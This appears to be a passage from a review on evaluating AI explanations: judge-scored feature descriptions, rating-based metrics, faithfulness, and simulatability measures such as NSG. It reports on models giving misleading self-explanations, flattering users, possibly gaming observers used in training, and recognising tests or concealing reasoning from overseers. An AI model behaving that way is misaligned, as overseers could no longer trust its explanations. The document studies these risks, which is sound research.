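A judge can sometimes score well without using the description. SAEBench mixes four passages chosen because they activate the feature with ten random ones. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that answered "no" for every passage would be right on 10 out of 14, or 71 per cent.

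Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a similar flaw in OpenAI's simulation benchmark, which lists the passages with the most activity first. A rule that predicted activity in the first five passages had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activity, while GPT-4's published predictions reached 0.160. On ordinary text without this ordering, another scoring model reached 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Scores can therefore reflect the description if the test is well designed. Chen recommends reporting scores alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description.

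*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to how researchers set up the scoring procedure. It also cites earlier evidence that scoring can reward misleading descriptions.

Some researchers instead ask a language model to rate how interpretable a feature is. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of human annotators on 100 features, and most differed by less than two points. That is a loose standard, because the average ratings of two competing methods in the paper were closer than that, at about 3.7 to 4.0 for one and above 4.4 for the other. All 100 features also came from the paper's own method, so the check could not show whether GPT-4o favours that method over its rivals. *ScopeSAE* (2026) also checked GPT-4o's ratings against human annotators.

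### Raters who disagree

Most fitted metrics predict a single rating for everyone. If three annotators rate a heatmap 5 and two rate it 1, the PASTA-score's training target is 5, and the two low ratings have no effect. Averaging would give 3.4, which matches neither group's rating. Removing explanations that readers disagree about, as in the football study, makes a predictor look more accurate but leaves it untested on those cases.

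Differences in background may explain some of the disagreement. Domnich and colleagues grouped their participants by how they rated, and the groups differed in machine-learning experience (*p* = .03) and medical background (*p* = .02). But they tested six characteristics, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Giving a language model a persona is an easy way to allow for different readers, but only real managers or end users can show whether the model rates as they would.

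Few of these studies tested their predictor on new people. PASTA was tested on new images and explanation methods but not on new annotators, and the satisfaction model was trained and tested on data from the same participants. A developer with different users therefore has little evidence that either model would predict those users' judgements.

### Optimising against the fitted score

Even an imperfect score can help a developer choose among existing explanations. Suppose a score correlates at 0.5 with people's ratings and the developer picks the best-scoring of ten explanations. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the chosen explanation's score will be about 1.54 standard deviations above average, and its expected rating about 0.77 standard deviations above average. Kazmierczak and colleagues used PASTA this way to pick a heatmap method for each image. Average faithfulness did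 not fall (0.063 for the selected heatmaps, 0.058 across all methods), though both values are very low.

Creating new explanations to raise the score is riskier, because the search can find heatmaps unlike any that people rated. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried this with RISE, which covers random parts of an image and combines the masks that best preserve the classifier's output. They changed the weight of each mask to:

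weight = *λ* × PASTA-score + (1 − *λ*) × class probability

With *λ* = 0 this is ordinary RISE, and with *λ* = 1 the classifier's output no longer affects the weight. They show the results for two images:

| Image | *λ* | PASTA-score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or hotel | 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 |
| Home or hotel | 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 |
| Home or hotel | 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 |
| Renaissance building | 0 | 2.82 | 0.069 |
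| Renaissance building | 0.7 | 2.96 | 0.073 |
| Renaissance building | 1 | 3.15 | 0.067 |

For the home or hotel, using only the PASTA-score cut faithfulness by two-thirds, and the heatmap highlighted some invented regions and omitted real ones. For the other building, faithfulness hardly changed. Two images cannot show how common either result is. The gains in PASTA-score are only predictions, so a developer would need new ratings to find out whether people prefer the optimised heatmaps.

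## Should explanations be scored by what people think of them?

Even a metric that predicted ratings perfectly would measure only what people think of an explanation, and researchers disagree about whether that is what quality means. Some argue that human approval should play no part in judging faithfulness. Others argue that explanations exist for people, so people's opinions are the standard. Much recent work instead scores explanations by what they let an observer predict or do.

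### Keeping approval out of the score

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not use people's ratings, because people cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model. They would also exclude right answers supplied by people, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They exclude users' performance too, because it can improve with unfaithful explanations, as in their example of random highlights.

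What remains is to test the explanation against the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind such tests:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Stability metrics rely on this.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Removal metrics rely on this.

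Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt all three for language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and deleting a comma can change an answer. A model may also use general knowledge to give the same answer after the relevant words are removed. Excluding people from the scoring therefore removes one source of error but leaves others.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify the model and so lose information. They want a graded measure that would let researchers call a method faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

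The main objection is that a faithful explanation explains nothing if nobody can use it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model's raw weights, which are perfectly faithful by definition but which people can hardly interpret. Jacovi and Goldberg can reply that they want faithfulness judged separately, but not as the only criterion. They could still reject a printout of the weights for being unreadable, but they rule out a single score in which readability makes up for inaccuracy. However, whether an explanation is "faithful enough to be useful" depends on the use, so their graded measure cannot ignore the reader altogether.

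### Asking the reader

The best argument for ratings is that some qualities of an explanation depend entirely on its reader. Asking the refused applicant is a more reliable way than any formula to find out whether the bank's letter answered her question and whether she could follow it. A letter she can't follow doesn't explain the decision to her, even if it describes the model accurately.

Better-designed ratings would address some of the usual complaints about them. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend taking raters' expertise into account and accepting that several explanations can be valid. For example, two annotators may give different reasons for calling the same post hateful, so scoring against a single reference explanation would unfairly penalise one of them.

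The objection is that optimising for approval rewards persuasion. Language models already tend to agree with their users or flatter them, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think this makes people more willing to accept explanations that match their beliefs. A developer who kept the highest-rated explanations would keep persuasive explanations of wrong answers as well as good ones of right answers.

Ratings would be more useful if they came from better-informed people, such as experts or users who have compared the explanation with the model's other answers. But users who make that comparison are already testing what the explanation predicts, and their ratings only record the result. Ratings are harder to replace for clarity or tone, where the aim is to measure the reader's reaction.

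### Predicting the next answer

*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation of one answer lets people infer the model's answers to related inputs. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and gives the explanation "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it does, the explanation is accurate about the model, though wrong about birds; otherwise, it has misled the reader.

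Chen and colleagues split this into two measures:

precision = related inputs where the reader's inference matches the model's answer / related inputs where the reader can infer an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of inputs where the reader can infer an answer

Suppose the bank says it refuses anyone with a balance below $14,000, and a reader considers ten other applicants. Six have less than that, so the reader can predict that they will be refused, but can't predict the outcome for the other four. If the model refuses five of the six, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Generality is higher if the six differ widely in age and income.

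Chen and colleagues applied these measures to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two leading models in 2023. When people made the predictions on yes/no general-knowledge questions, precision was between 77 and 84 per cent. It dropped from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, so the measure can detect a bad explanation.

Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility. Among four explanations of the same input, the average correlation between the two was 0.012, while annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388. Each precision score rests on only five or six inputs on average, so noise must have weakened the correlation. But even if noise made up 75 per cent of the variation in precision and 60 per cent of the variation in plausibility, a true correlation of 0.3 would still have appeared as about 0.09. Chen and colleagues conclude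 that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more precise.

### Predicting with and without the explanation

High precision does not show that the explanation helped, because an observer might have predicted the answers anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had each observer predict twice. The observer saw a model's answer to one question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and then a similar question about another patient. It predicted the model's second answer without the model's self-explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved, which they call normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

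NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they did not help, and a negative score means they made prediction worse.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The two questions in a pair usually came from real records that differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers, and the table averages their results for six of the 18 models.

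| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

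Explanations from all 18 models helped observers on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. But 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them.

In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, the model swerved into the men. The stated principle sounds reasonable, but a reader who relied on it would predict the wrong action in the second case.

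Some errors arise because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even an observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8 per cent. The measured NSG was much lower, at 35.6 per cent.

### Can a language model stand in for a person?

That study used no human observers. Chen and colleagues had earlier found some support for using language models instead. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people (kappa 0.486) about as well as people agreed with each other (0.504). However, Chen and colleagues had told everyone to judge what the explanation logically implied, which leaves less room for disagreement than an open prediction does.

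A direct comparison of people and language models is less encouraging. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain that could easily be chance in so small a sample, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. On the same task, strong language models gained about 15 percentage points in accuracy and weaker ones about 30. Part of the models' larger gain may come from answering more often, because they could decide that an answer was impossible to infer, while people always had to guess.

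The language model's yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time. Hong and Roth also describe people who changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

A language model may also predict a classifier's output correctly by answering the question itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested observers on equal numbers of a classifier's right and wrong outputs. An observer that always gave the correct label would score 0.5 on average. But on several datasets, observers who saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must have reproduced at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes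 without any explanation. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

Hiding the class names blocks this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", then supplied an "explanation" that only linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon". It outscored every real method they tested, although it gave no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including an empty explanation like this as a baseline, testing more of the model's mistakes, and using several observers.

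Instructions may not stop observers from predicting the correct answer instead of the model's. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the observer's prompt warns that the model makes mistakes and that predicting the correct answer will not work. But when Poché and colleagues explicitly told their observers to simulate the classifier, scores generally fell.

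Language models remain useful for discarding explanations that carry little information, but finding out whether an explanation helps people still requires testing it on people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which also used a language model as the observer, found that fluent rewriting did not necessarily make explanations more useful for prediction, and that plain sentences built from a template helped more.

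### Does a correct prediction prove a true account?

An explanation can help people predict a model's decisions and still be wrong about what the model uses. Suppose the bank's model uses only balances, but the explanation given is that it refuses people with low incomes. If income and balance are both low or both high for 90 of 100 test applicants, a reader who believes the explanation will predict those 90 decisions correctly. The reader's predictions will be wrong only for the other ten, who have a low income and a high balance or the reverse.

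The choice of test cases therefore matters as much as the formula. Mayne and colleagues used real records to avoid unnatural inputs, such as medically inconsistent patient data. But those records preserve the correlations that let a false account predict well, so a strict test needs extra cases in which the rival accounts predict different outcomes.

To test whether models have privileged self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations scored higher for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of such knowledge. But the replacements scored roughly nine-tenths as high, so most of the gain does not require access to how the model reached its answer.

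Some of the improvement may come from correcting the observers' tendency to expect too many changes. Without an explanation, they expected the model to change its answer in 17 to 39 per cent of the cases where it did not. With one, that fell to 12 to 20 per cent. Text that only made observers expect fewer changes could therefore raise the score, although Mayne and colleagues report that their conclusions held with other baselines.

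Even perfect prediction of a model's behaviour would show that an explanation of its reasoning is true only if models that behave alike also reason alike, which is Jacovi and Goldberg's first assumption. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining an explanation more modestly, as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test rather than an account of the model's internal computation.

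They also show that information about a model's internals does not necessarily help an observer predict its behaviour. They gave a language model the transcript of another model's response and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading the other model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the predictions. The tools' outputs usually contained references to both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely indicated that one caused the other.

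Developers can also exploit a prediction score. Chen and colleagues suggest training models directly on it, and Mayne and colleagues suggest the same for NSG. A model might then learn to write whatever helps the particular observer used in training. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a method gained 35 points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but only 2 on more general questions. A prediction score is still harder to fake than approval, since the model's next answer can contradict the explanation.

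### Explanations to act on

Users often have goals other than predicting a model's behavior. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by *actionability*, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They call this a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

One paper suggests measuring whether explanations improve people's accuracy, calibration, speed and workload compared with no explanation, and whether people make fewer harmful decisions to overrule the system. It also suggests testing whether non-experts can tell when to trust an output and when to ask for human review. It is an opinion paper, so it offers no evidence that a system's explanations of its own outputs pass these tests.

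Their main example fits poorly with their insistence on faithfulness. They propose that a language model present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, who would treat its text as arguments, not as a report of its reasoning. The doctor can check whether a patient has a fever and whether fever supports the diagnosis. If both are true, the argument is useful even if it played no part in the model's answer. Faithfulness becomes essential when her decision depends on the model itself, such as whether to trust its next diagnosis.

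### What the disagreement is about

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides imagine different uses for explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg have in mind a judge who takes an explanation as evidence of how a model assessed a defendant. People who defend ratings are more likely to be thinking of a customer who wants a clear answer, and each side can be right about its own case.

The user matters too, since a feature attribution that helps an engineer may tell the applicant nothing.

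There is also a factual disagreement about whether people can detect errors. If readers noticed most false explanations, they would give them low ratings, and approval would be a reasonable guide to quality. The less readers can check, the more someone else has to check before asking what they think.

### Choosing a measure

When developers debug a model, they can test an explanation themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. One proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. With the names "a" and "b" instead, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Explanations used for debugging should be scored by whether the changes they recommend have the predicted effect, and by how quickly they lead developers to the fault. A wrong explanation wastes an experiment, and whether developers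 liked it hardly matters.

The refused applicant cannot run the bank's model, so the bank or an auditor should first check that the model would approve her at $14,000, at somewhat higher balances, and when she is a year or two older. Researchers can then ask people in her position what they would do next and whether it would get them the loan. Ratings are useful at this point for choosing the clearest of the accurate explanations. The observers should be people, since Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

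Someone overseeing a model needs to know when its explanations fail, and an average score can hide the failures. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of 33.7 per cent across all of Mayne and colleagues' datasets but −30.4 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where its explanations made the observers' predictions worse. An overseer should look at the kinds of case where explanations do worst and at the share of explanations that mislead every observer. If the overseer is itself a language model, testing explanations with that model tests them on their real user.

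Even these figures come from settings where the models had no clear reason to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues leave open how the figures relate to settings where a model might try to conceal its reasoning, and they occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised the test. A good prediction score gives overseers reason to keep reading a model's explanations, but they still need to check what it does.
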